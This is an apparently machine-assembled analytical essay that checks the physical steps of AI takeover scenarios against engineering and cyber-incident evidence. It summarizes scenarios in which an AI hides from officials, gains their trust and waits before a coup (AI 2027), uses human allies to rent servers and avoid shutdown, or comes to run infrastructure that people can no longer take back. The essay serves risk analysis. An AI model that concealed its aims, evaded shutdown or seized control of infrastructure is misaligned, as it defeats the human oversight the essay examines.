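# Testing the physical realism of AI takeover scenarios against engineering evidence

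## What takeover scenarios assume about the physical world

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against people's will, with or without mass death. Many takeover scenarios involve physical infrastructure, with power grids failing, reactors breaking down, or factories and data centres coming under new control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a popular summary from September 2026, lists a huge cyberattack on infrastructure among the routes that worry experts.

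A takeover scenario is a chain of steps. Some depend on what future AI systems will be able to do and what they will aim at, which nobody can look up. Others depend on machines that exist today, such as how far a power failure spreads, how long engineers need to restart a grid, and what a reactor building withstands. Engineers have measured or experienced much of this, so the physical steps can be checked one at a time.

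*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that discussion of a sudden loss of control tends to focus less on concrete scenarios than on keeping AI from becoming superintelligent (far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task) or giving it acceptable goals. The paper's own diagram of such a case has three boxes: a superintelligent AI, its actions in the physical world, and human extinction. Nearly everything an engineer would ask about is in the middle box. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each arrow in such a diagram needs its own argument, because evidence for one step does not automatically support the others.

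### Three different outcomes

Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean that every human dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. These three outcomes need to be considered separately, because evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

A *costly disaster* can kill a great many people and take years to repair, but people stay in charge and rebuild. *Human extinction* means that no humans remain alive, so even a catastrophe that killed billions would not qualify. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that an extinction argument has much more to explain, because people live all over the planet and some depend far less than others on modern infrastructure. *Permanent loss of control* means that people survive, perhaps in comfort, but can no longer influence civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to change that. Sienicki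 and Sienicki add *irreversible collapse*, in which survivors never regain the capacity to rebuild. It can begin just as a costly disaster does, so anyone who predicts it has to explain why recovery would never come, not only show that the damage would be terrible.

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in doing so. He describes three forms that disempowerment could take. Under *domination*, AI systems use illegitimate power to make people do things they would not otherwise do. Under *incapacitation*, people lose the ability to get food and shelter and build a decent life. Under *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. These distinctions matter for infrastructure scenarios because a long failure of electricity and water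 supplies would incapacitate millions of people without giving an AI any say over the future. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting AI that powerful is still speculative.

Permanence is the hard part of the definition of takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts a situation as loss of control when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole classification on the distinction between these two cases, and adds that the impossible cases need not end in extinction. Other sources use the term more loosely. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found enough variety in existing definitions to propose three grades of its own: deviation, bounded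 loss of control and strict loss of control. The definition at the head of this section counts a struggle as a takeover only if people never win it, so one they win with enormous losses is a disaster but not a takeover.

### The chain, and the route that skips most of it

Stripped of plot, a takeover by way of infrastructure has six steps.

| Step | What has to happen | Evidence that bears on it |
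|---|---|---|
| Access | The AI gets into the computers that run physical equipment | Records of intrusions into industrial systems |
| Physical effect | The intrusion changes the process itself, from a short stoppage to wrecked equipment | Records of attacks; impact studies of reactor buildings |
| Spread | The effects reach whole regions or countries | The scale of past attacks and blackouts |
| Duration | The damage outlasts people's efforts to repair it | Grid restoration data; replacement times for equipment |
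| Survival | The AI keeps running amid the damage | Research on what data centres need from human-run industry |
| Lasting control | People cannot shut down, isolate or replace the AI | Research on shutdown and on dependence |

Takeover scenarios often assume that gaining access to a computer system is the same as causing a physical effect. An intrusion is unauthorised entry to a computer system, and it may change nothing in the physical world. Attacking many targets at once also requires operational capacity, meaning the necessary people, skills, preparation and coordination. AI might supply some of that more cheaply than human attackers can.

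Damage wide enough and long enough to disable human society would also tend to cut off the electricity, spare parts and repair crews that keep the AI's own hardware running. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, encountered this problem when his team asked whether AI could succeed in killing everyone. His Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) lists four things the AI would need: extinction as an objective, control of the key physical systems, the ability to win human help and stay hidden for long enough, and the ability to carry on without people. The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of them would fail, but this applies only to extinction. An AI that left people alive to run the power stations would not need to carry on without them, but it would have to keep them working for it.

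The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the AI the opportunity. Engineering records can help assess the environment and some of the capabilities, but not the AI's propensity to use them harmfully.

Other scenarios reach the same end without an attack. People hand decisions to AI systems because the systems do the work better or more cheaply, human institutions lose the ability to challenge or reverse those decisions, and eventually people have no realistic way to regain control. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this as a separate sequence and note that delegation alone is not disempowerment as long as people can still replace the systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both passively ceding control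 and AI actively undermining it as loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reviews several accounts, including one in which incremental disruption leaves humans "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

Bales leaves this route out of his definition because no AI seizes anything, but it still produces a takeover in the broader sense if people later want control back and cannot get it. The AI already has the operator's login, so neither the difficulty of breaking into a control system nor the strength of a reactor building matters. This route depends almost entirely on the last step in the table. The two routes can also reinforce each other. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that dependence may reduce people's options for intervening, and that a catastrophe may speed up disempowerment.

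### How grids, control systems and containments work

A power grid stores almost no electricity in its wires, so power stations and batteries must at every moment supply almost exactly what customers are using plus what the lines lose as heat. On most large grids, the big generators turn in step with one another, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is 50 or 60 cycles per second depending on the country. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow slightly and the frequency falls, and it rises when there is too much supply. Automatic controls and human operators adjust output in response. If a shortfall is too large for them to correct, automatic devices cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest.

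Grids also have protective equipment that disconnects a line, transformer or generator when conditions go outside safe limits. This is meant to prevent damage, because a disconnected transformer can go back into service quickly, whereas a burnt-out one has to be replaced. But when a line disconnects, the power it carried shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload and disconnect too. Engineers call this a cascading failure, and it can black out a large area even when most of the equipment there is undamaged. Restarting is slow partly because many power stations need outside electricity to start up. Operators begin with a few that do not, which is called a black start.

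Computers do much of the adjusting. An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers and controllers that runs a physical process. Its basic unit is a loop, which the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes in three parts. A sensor measures something, such as pressure. A controller compares the reading with a target. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, then changes the process. A home thermostat works the same way, though industrial loops may repeat every few milliseconds. For equipment spread over a wide area, such as a pipeline or a transmission network, operators use a kind of ICS called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which gathers readings from distant sites into one control centre and sends commands back. Many devices in the field are also programmed to act without commands from the centre.

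Engineers expect all of this to break down sometimes, so they build in fallbacks. One is manual operation, which lets people keep a plant running, or shut it down in an orderly way, when the computers fail or their readings look wrong. Another is the safety system, a set of sensors, logic and actuators used only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Designers often keep it independent of the ordinary controls so that a fault in one does not disable the other, although some newer designs let the two communicate.

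Manual control and redundancy both have limits as fallbacks. NIST notes that people may be unable to meet the timing demands of some processes reliably. It also cautions that the redundancy protecting SCADA systems against faults may not be enough against a malicious attack. A long record of safe operation mostly shows that a system can cope with accidents, not with an attacker looking for a way around the backup.

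A nuclear reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, and operators have to remove this decay heat for a long time. If cooling fails, the fuel can overheat and release radioactive material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Containment structure* describes the containment as a gas-tight enclosure around the reactor, usually a dome of steel-reinforced concrete, that confines radioactive products in an accident. The containment does not cool the fuel, so whether an impact could breach the dome is a separate question from whether the plant could lose its cooling. Scenarios sometimes treat the two as one.

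### How the steps combine

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI attempting a takeover has an 80% chance of causing serious physical effects. If it manages that, it has a 60% chance of spreading them widely. If it manages that too, it has a 5% chance of keeping people from ever recovering control. The chance of the whole chain is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.024

or 2.4%. Make the physical effects certain and the total only rises to 3%. Raise the weak link from 5% to 50% and the total becomes 24%. A long argument about whether AI could damage a power station may therefore hardly move the result, if the real obstacle lies further along.

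But a takeover needs only one route to work. With four independent attack routes, each at 2.4%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.976⁴, or about 9%. A single attack route at 2.4% and a handover route at 10%, which involves no attack, together come to about 12%, most of it from the handover. Additional routes add less when they share an obstacle. If all the attack routes depend on the same event, and that event has a 5% chance of happening, their combined chance cannot exceed 5%, however many routes there are.

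Steps within a chain are rarely independent either. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be weak, with a 10% chance of success at each of three steps, or strong, with a 90% chance at each. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct probability of completing all three is the average of 0.1³ and 0.9³, which is 36.5%. An AI that has succeeded at the early steps is probably strong, so it is more likely to succeed at the later ones than the initial 50% suggests.

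Forecasts that multiply the probabilities of many steps have known pitfalls. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) uses this method itself, and concedes that accepting it nearly guarantees a small answer. The paper names two mistakes, which are leaving out parallel routes and using the plain probability of a step where the calculation needs its probability given the earlier steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith breaks the argument for AI catastrophe into premises and puts the overall risk by 2070 above 10%. He warns that adding premises tends to lower the total, because people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, while using too few can hide how many conditions must hold. He treats his premise-based estimates as lower bounds, since catastrophe could also happen in other ways.

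Nobody has the data to replace the invented numbers with real ones. According to Axios, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has himself put the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone giving such figures is making a wild guess. Engineering evidence can only show which steps in a scenario are weak, and which of those weak steps every route to takeover requires.

### "Has never happened" and "cannot happen"

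Much of that evidence will be that no attack has ever produced a particular effect. Its strength depends on how many attempts there were and how closely they resembled the case in question. If thirty independent attempts all fail, a true success rate of one in ten is still barely plausible, since it would produce that result about 4% of the time. And if the attackers were people with limited money and reasons for restraint, their failures are weak evidence about an attacker with neither limit. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, makes the related point about human survival that some present threats are new and that human activity created them.

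"Cannot happen" is a stronger claim and needs a reason, such as a shortage of energy or a part that nobody can make without a working factory. Even then the reasoning may contain a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) gives this a simple form. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose analysts calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that their argument is flawed. If the risk in that case is one in a thousand, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the analysts' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. Short arguments are less likely to contain such errors because they have fewer places to go wrong. It takes a much longer argument to show that no intruder could ever defeat a particular safety system than to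 show that a computer stops without electricity.

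## Four views on how much the physical world limits AI takeover

Everyone in this debate accepts that computers need electricity and that factories take time to build, but people disagree about how much such facts would hinder an AI that was trying to take control. Some think the physical world makes takeover very hard. Others expect that an AI with enough skill, or enough copies of itself, would overcome the difficulties. Still others expect people to hand over the machinery willingly, in which case it hardly matters how hard it would be to seize. Researchers who study attacks on power grids treat severe damage as a danger whether or not a takeover follows.

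### Physical barriers are high

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made this case in a 2023 essay, *Why I'm not worried about AI taking over the world*, in his newsletter Understanding AI. Intelligence helps anyone who wants to take over the world, Lee wrote, but "you can't control the world without manpower, infrastructure, natural resources", and a rogue AI would start with none of these. His argument has four premises:

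1. Controlling the world takes labour, machinery and raw materials, and intelligence alone does not supply them.
2. Computers depend on people for physical work such as repairing power lines and replacing servers, and few if any robots can do that work.
3. A force able to defeat the world's armies takes large factories, many workers and a long time to build.
4. People would notice the build-up and stop it.

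In a reply to readers, Lee imagined giving the AI a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers. Lee argued that in most of the developed world it would still need a permit to build a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. The workers would realise what they were building, and some would report it. Building on a deserted island would first require a port and an airport, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could produce plenty of small arms, but a global war also requires heavy equipment.

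The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Critics of takeover scenarios point out that such projects need precision factories, particular materials, rounds of testing, and know-how that people gain only by doing the work. One commenter on Lee's essay argued that if Europeans had arrived in the Americas without guns, they would have needed decades to make any from scratch.

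Another commenter objected that an AI could earn money through remote jobs and pay people to act for it in places it could not reach. This may well make up for its lack of a body, but it helps less if the AI needs an army, because each additional person it hires could report it.

Lee has since put numbers on his view in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They discuss when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning that it has the factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep growing even if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

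Lee's reasons come mostly from reporting on robots. The human hand senses touch and controls force far better than any robot hand, and a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. Starship's sidewalk delivery robots seemed to work well when Lee visited six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee cannot say exactly why. He also doubts that an AI would have all the knowledge it needed. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, even with the machines and textbooks left behind.

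Cotra suspects that control software limits today's humanoid robots more than their bodies do, so better AI would make existing designs much more useful. She expects companies to train AI on the work of chip plants because chips are scarce and the work is valuable, and she thinks more capable systems could learn unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. Cotra and Lee largely agree about what evidence would settle the matter. A rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would persuade Lee that he was wrong. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years, Cotra would forecast a later date for the robot route.

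Lee concedes that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, and hopes they would refuse. His timeline of decades therefore applies to an AI that does without people. If an AI keeps people working, their protection is their willingness to refuse, which has little to do with engineering.

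### Skill and numbers overcome the barriers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs could defeat all of humanity without being smarter than people. He assumes an AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Using earlier estimates by Cotra, Karnofsky calculated that the computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers.

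Karnofsky's argument requires the AIs to match skilled people, exist in enormous numbers, coordinate against humanity, and find somewhere safe from shutdown. He deliberately sets aside why they would want to attack. He suggests that human allies could provide the safe place by renting property and servers, and that the AIs could then do research and build up robots and military equipment there. Lee says he "just couldn't get over" the idea that AIs could then develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation, since Karnofsky does not say what they would build or how long it would take.

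Lee and Karnofsky assume partly different starting conditions. Lee's AI starts with nothing and has to apply for a permit. Karnofsky expects that by the time of any conflict, people will have put AIs to work throughout the economy, perhaps with direct control of robots and weapons. In that case, the factories would already exist, and it would seem normal for an AI to run them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. On The Great Simplification podcast (*TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript*, 2025), Soares describes AIs that think 10,000 times faster than people, copy themselves, never sleep, and build their own infrastructure and technology in pursuit of something nobody wanted. He thinks people most likely would not survive. On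 the Clearer Thinking podcast, he says that AIs that cared nothing for people and used the world's resources for their own ends would tend to kill people as a side effect, even if they hated no one.

This argument has three main premises: the AI's goals leave no room for people, it thinks much better and faster than they do, and it can turn that advantage into physical power. Nate Hagens, who hosts The Great Simplification, questioned the third premise by pointing out that AIs need electricity. In an earlier scenario by Yudkowsky, the AI avoids most of the supply problem by building microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air. Critics answer that nobody knows how to make such machines, and that finding out would take years of laboratory work. But Soares's conclusion does not depend on any single technology, so ruling one out does little to refute it. This also makes the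 argument hard to test, because engineers have few specific steps to examine.

The most detailed scenario of this kind is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025. The takeover happens in one of its two endings, where the United States and China keep racing. By the end of 2027, an AI called Agent-5 is well on its way to becoming a trusted adviser to most senior US officials. It could attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it waits. During 2028, both countries let AI plan new factories in special economic zones exempt from normal regulations, where human workers take instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of that year, the zones produce a million new robots a month. The American and Chinese AIs later merge into one, which spreads the zones around the world and kills almost everyone with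 biological weapons in mid-2030.

The authors argue that the build-up could be fast because countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks in the Second World War, and a superintelligent planner might do something similar faster. They add that a car plant today produces about its own weight in cars within a year, so a fully robotic economy might be able to copy itself in that time too. They estimate that the zones' economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster while it could still trade with people. They put the overall speed-up in economic growth at about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 32. Given their figure of about twenty years for the present doubling time, this implies a new doubling time of seven or eight months.

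Cotra puts current production at about 10,000 humanoid robots a year. A million a month is 12 million a year, or 1,200 times as many. Reaching that rate would take about ten doublings, which is ten years if production doubled every year, whereas *AI 2027* allows about one year after the arrival of superintelligence. The comparison is not exact, because the scenario includes many kinds of robots. Still, ordinary growth in the robot industry would be far too slow, so the scenario requires a wartime-style conversion of existing factories.

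With 12 million robots built in the first year and production doubling every year after that, the total passes 100 million in the fourth year. Lee thinks it would take ten to twenty years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. Lee's estimate for this step is therefore about three to five times as long, and it doesn't include the time needed to produce the prototype.

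*AI 2027* also puts people's last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, before the robot build-up begins. By then the AI has won the trust of the people who could stop it. The robots come later, and the AI needs them to survive without people. Even if the robot build-up took thirty years instead of two, people in this story might still lose control on the same date, though they would live longer afterwards.

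The authors have revised their timing repeatedly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A bigger change came in November, with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

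These revisions make the first half of the scenario look more realistic than it did a year ago. But they concern intellectual work, and provide little evidence about how fast factories could build reliable robots. The AI Futures Project's other recent scenario, *AI 2040*, does not retract the earlier one. It recommends that the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. If they do not, superintelligence arrives in 2030 in the scenario.

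### No seizure needed

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, an essay that gives its author's own opinion and not the institute's, reaches a similar end without a battle. It predicts that superintelligent AI will come to run important parts of the economy and infrastructure because "Humans will hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically". The argument goes roughly like this:

- Companies and governments give AI more work whenever doing so makes money, saves lives or speeds up research.
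- An AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be the best available at most tasks, so it would already be running much of the economy.
- Organisations that insist on understanding every decision lose out to those that do not.
- By the time the danger is clear, people depend on the AI too heavily, and disagree too much, to switch it off.

The essay illustrates the competitive pressure with two hypothetical investment firms that have equally good trading AIs. One has a team that studies each recommendation before acting on it, and the other follows its AI blindly. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it trades much faster. The essay also gives a real example from 2016, when Google used a DeepMind AI to manage energy use at its data centres and cut the energy needed for cooling by 40%. This is good evidence that companies will let AI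 run physical equipment when it saves money. It is weaker evidence that they could not go back, since Google could presumably have returned to its old controls and paid the higher energy bill.

Lee's first three premises could be true without affecting this argument. A factory may take years to build, but that delay doesn't protect people if they then put an AI in charge of it. The argument conflicts with his last premise, that people would notice the danger and stop it. Lee's remedy is for people to keep control of the physical world, and a reply under his essay accepts that putting AI in charge of everything would mean trouble if it turned against us. Lee and MIRI's author therefore agree about what would happen if people gave up control, but disagree about whether people will do so.

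Physical limits do matter at one point in MIRI's argument. MIRI expects AIs either to seize the infrastructure they run or to use it to set up their own power supplies and supply chains. Seizing existing infrastructure could leave them dependent on human workers, while building their own raises all the questions about robots, repairs and chip plants that Cotra and Lee debate. MIRI explicitly sets aside the details of how an escaped AI might build an independent base.

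### Severe damage is a separate danger

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) examines a much more specific scenario, in which people use AI to help them carry out a cyberattack that causes $100 billion in economic damage. Such an attack would be far more disruptive than any cyberattack on a power grid so far. The researchers consider it possible and say that the most capable states may already be able to do it. The scenario doesn't require an AI to have its own goals or anyone to end up in control of the country afterwards.

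The view depends on three claims. The first is that severe damage to infrastructure does not require superintelligence. The second is that the main obstacle is operational capacity, because an attacker would have to coordinate many skills against many targets, so an AI that was good at only one technical task would not be enough. The third is that people would still be in charge after power was restored. GovAI's researchers argue for the first two in detail. The third is implicit in their choice to measure the harm in dollars, which would make little sense if nobody recovered. Michael Vermeer's team at RAND similarly distinguished disaster from extinction.

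This view implies that precautions against blackouts are warranted whatever one thinks about takeover. It also implies that the risk of blackouts and the risk of takeover shouldn't be used to measure each other. GovAI's researchers think that AI capable of helping less skilled attackers do $100 billion of damage to a grid would probably pose more serious risks in other areas too.

What these accounts say about the physical world varies a great deal:

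| Account | Physical steps it describes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Human allies rent property and servers, and AIs build up robots and military equipment there | What they build, from what materials, and how long it takes |
| Soares, in interviews | AIs build their own infrastructure and technology | Where the energy comes from, and the order and timing of the steps |
| *AI 2027* | Factory conversion, a million robots a month, doubling times, mining equipment and solar panels | How robots become durable and dexterous enough; whether raw materials keep up |
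| MIRI | AI takes over the running of infrastructure through ordinary business decisions | How it would build power supplies and supply chains of its own |
| GovAI | A vast blackout, from damaged equipment or a cascading failure that attackers keep going | Nothing about lasting control, which is outside the scenario |

### Does the human record apply to AI?

Much of the disagreement is about how far past experience applies to a superintelligence. Lee expects the next machines to spread more slowly than people predict, because robots and self-driving cars did. GovAI's researchers also compare their scenario with known attacks, but they accept that a future attack could be worse than any so far.

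People on the other side say the record shows only what humans have managed. *AI 2027* compares predicting a superintelligence's strategy to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. One of Lee's readers went further, writing that the only limits we can reason about are a superintelligence's goals and the laws of physics.

Both sides are right about some of the evidence, depending on why people failed or took so long. If attackers failed to black out a country because they had too few experts, that is little evidence that an AI would fail, since it could copy its best expert a million times. But if the equipment could not physically do what the attackers wanted, an AI would face the same limit.

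Expertise, planning and coordination are the limits that intelligence is most likely to relax. An AI could learn several trades at once, work around the clock and keep thousands of copies of itself working to the same plan. The main obstacle GovAI identifies, operational capacity, consists largely of these limits, so it is less reassuring against a very capable AI than against a criminal gang.

Intelligence can do less to speed up manufacturing and transport. A ship carrying ore takes weeks to cross an ocean. An AI could plan the shipments better or order more ships, but it would still have to wait for the ore to arrive and the ships to be built. The strength of existing materials is even harder to change, because a concrete wall is equally strong regardless of the attacker's intelligence.

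A simple formula shows why faster thinking has diminishing returns. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project and an AI does that part *s* times faster, the project takes

(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*

of its original time. Assume, purely for illustration, that half of the F-35's fifteen years went on thinking and half on building and testing. An AI that thought fifty times faster would cut the total to about 7.7 years. An infinitely fast one would still need 7.5.

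*AI 2027* includes a similar bottleneck. At one point, 300,000 copies of an AI do research at about fifty times human speed, which is as much thinking as 15 million people could do. Yet algorithmic progress speeds up by only about fifty times, because the copies share a limited supply of computing power for their experiments. *AI 2027* therefore accepts that intelligence does not remove every other constraint, but holds that progress would still be fast enough.

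They also reply to the formula by arguing that better technology can shrink the physical part as well. Instead of building the F-35, an AI might design something that does the same job and is much easier to make. They note that some plants and insects double their numbers in weeks and bacteria in hours, so a robot economy's doubling time of a year could be a big overestimate. They broadly agree with the treatment of rapid industrial growth in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a report by the research organisation Forethought on what very fast AI progress would bring. Cotra thinks small, partly biological machines that copy themselves could come even before capable robots, with a superintelligence directing the laboratory work. She finds it hard to put a very low probability on this.

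Lee does not rule out a manufacturing shortcut either, but thinks the new technology could itself take decades to develop. This seems to be the right objection. Bacteria show that matter can copy itself in hours, but not how long it would take to design a useful machine that does the same. The design work would need physical experiments, which take time. The shortcut saves time only if the AI can find it faster than it could have built ordinary factories. Nobody can say in advance whether it could, and the claim that the human record does not apply is hardest to answer here.

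A delay also protects people only if they use the time. Fifteen years is a serious obstacle to an AI that has to hide from suspicious officials, because each year brings another chance of discovery, but it is much less of an obstacle to an AI that those officials have put in charge of the factory. The AI in *AI 2027* waits more than two years after it could have attempted a coup, and people spend those years building what it needs.

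### What would settle the disagreement

Much of this turns on questions that engineers and historians can at least partly answer:

- **Damage from intrusions.** Attackers have broken into many industrial systems. If those who did little damage mainly lacked staff and planning, AI could change the picture quickly. If the equipment itself got in their way, Lee's side gains.
- **Nuclear plants.** Some scenarios count on reactors to turn a blackout or an attack into something far worse. That depends on both containment and cooling.
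- **Repair times.** A blackout that engineers can fix in days is a very different event from one that outlasts their spare parts.
- **Operational capacity.** GovAI's argument depends on how much of the work of a huge attack AI could take over, and on who would then be able to carry one out.
- **Survivors.** Much depends on how many people would live through a collapse, and on whether they could rebuild.
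- **Self-sufficiency.** The more people an AI needs to keep its chips running, the less damage it can afford to do.
- **Taking control back.** If people could reliably withdraw control from an AI that was running their infrastructure, MIRI's argument would fail. If they could not, the strength of the physical barriers to an attack would matter much less.

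## What cyberattacks on industrial systems have done

About once a week worldwide, a cyberattack stops or delays a factory, a pump or some other physical operation. Most of these attacks cause no physical damage, and no known cyberattack has left a whole country without power or water. The rate of serious damage is harder to estimate because the main datasets use different definitions of an attack and all miss incidents.

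### What the datasets count

The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) lists 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences in 2025, a quarter fewer than the 76 found for 2024. *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025* (Ginter) describes this as the first fall in six years. The report's dataset includes an attack only if it was deliberate, appears in public reports, and delayed production, damaged equipment, harmed the environment or hurt someone. It covers manufacturing, transport, heavy industry and utilities, but leaves out hospitals, shops and telephone networks.

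"Physical consequences" can be mild. The cases include a British book printer whose eight factories stopped for more than 12 days and a maker of crystal awards that delayed about 3% of its orders. An attack on office computers also counts if it stops production. In earlier years, attackers interfered directly with industrial controls in only about 30% of cases. In another 30%, owners shut down as a precaution, and in a further 30%, production relied on an office system that the attack had disabled. Trouble at a supplier or customer explained the remaining 10%. Ginter and colleagues could not update these shares for 2025 because 65% of the public reports gave too little detail. If direct interference still accounted for about 30% of cases, it occurred in about 17 of the 57.

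Most of the attackers were probably criminals using ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. But the security consultant Dale Peterson (2026), in *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, points out that only 23 of the 57 attacks could be identified as ransomware, down from 45 the year before. States and hacktivists (politically motivated amateurs) carried out 14, and the other 20 have no known attacker. Ginter and colleagues think most of these 20 were ransomware too, because hacktivists usually boast about their attacks and state attacks are rare. This guess is reasonable, but the claim that most of the 57 attacks were ransomware depends on it.

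Waterfall Security Solutions, which employs Ginter and publishes the dataset with the incident repository ICS STRIVE, sells the kind of hardware the report recommends for protecting industrial networks, so it benefits when the threat looks serious. Peterson objects to the report's statement that state and hacktivist attacks doubled. The combined total rose from 7 to 14, but state attacks fell from 6 to 3 while hacktivist attacks rose from 1 to 11, and Peterson thinks percentages are useless with numbers this small. Peterson still calls the report a favourite of its kind because it lists every incident for readers to check. Its forecast that attacks will rise again in 2026 and 2027 is much harder to check.

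START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, lists 524 incidents from January 1992 to July 2021 in its *Significant Multi-Domain Incidents against Critical Infrastructure (SMICI) Dataset* (2023). The dataset distinguishes *cyber-operational* incidents, in which attackers disrupt physical operations by disabling the business computers that support them, from *cyber-physical* incidents, in which attackers do physical damage through the industrial controls. Of the 474 incidents START could classify, only 23 were cyber-physical, which is about 5% and less than one a year. START attributed 39% of the cyber-physical incidents to states, compared with 8% of the others.

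Counts like these depend heavily on where researchers look. The United States accounts for more than 77% of START's incidents, partly because American news is easy to search. Its share was 19% in an earlier version with only 130 incidents. Counts depend just as much on definitions. The *Critical Infrastructure Ransomware Attacks (CIRA) Dataset* (Rege, 2026) has 2,291 records from November 2013 to the end of 2025, or nearly 190 a year, and it covers only ransomware. Treating that figure as a number of physical attacks would overstate the danger many times over.

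A campaign that hits hundreds of sites can also be counted as one incident or as hundreds. Waterfall's previous report gave a 146% rise in affected sites in 2024, but Peterson attributes this largely to three incidents that hit 600, 200 and 156 sites. The latest report doesn't give a total for sites.

All of these datasets miss incidents. *History of Industrial Control System Cyber Incidents*, from Idaho National Laboratory, estimates that most attacks on industrial control systems never become public. Ginter and colleagues are certain that their total is too low, though they doubt that many important incidents are missing. A company can hardly hide that it has shut a factory and sent the workers home, so the missing incidents are mostly small. People would notice a blackout across a whole region, but they might miss its cause if nobody looked for an intruder.

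### The best-known cases

| Case | Who was affected | Damage | Duration and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | A uranium enrichment plant | More than 1,000 centrifuges destroyed | Undetected for months; Iran replaced machines |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | About 225,000 customers | Some control equipment | About six hours; crews restored power by hand |
| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | Part of Kyiv | No lasting damage to the power supply | 75 minutes |
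| Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017 | The plant | No explosion or injuries | Two emergency shutdowns; the plant later restarted |
| Colonial Pipeline, United States, 2021 | Drivers in the south-east, who faced fuel shortages | None to the pipeline | About five days; the company restarted it |
| Lviv heating, Ukraine, January 2024 | More than 600 apartment buildings | No major damage reported | About two days, in freezing weather |
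| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | No customers lost power or heat | Control and communications devices | A short outage at one heat plant; operators restarted it |
| US water utilities, July 2026 | More than 100 systems targeted in at least 12 states | Pressure loss and some flooding | Hours in one town; longer manual operation elsewhere |
| UK power plant, July 2026 | No noticeable effect on national supply | Not disclosed | Four days offline |

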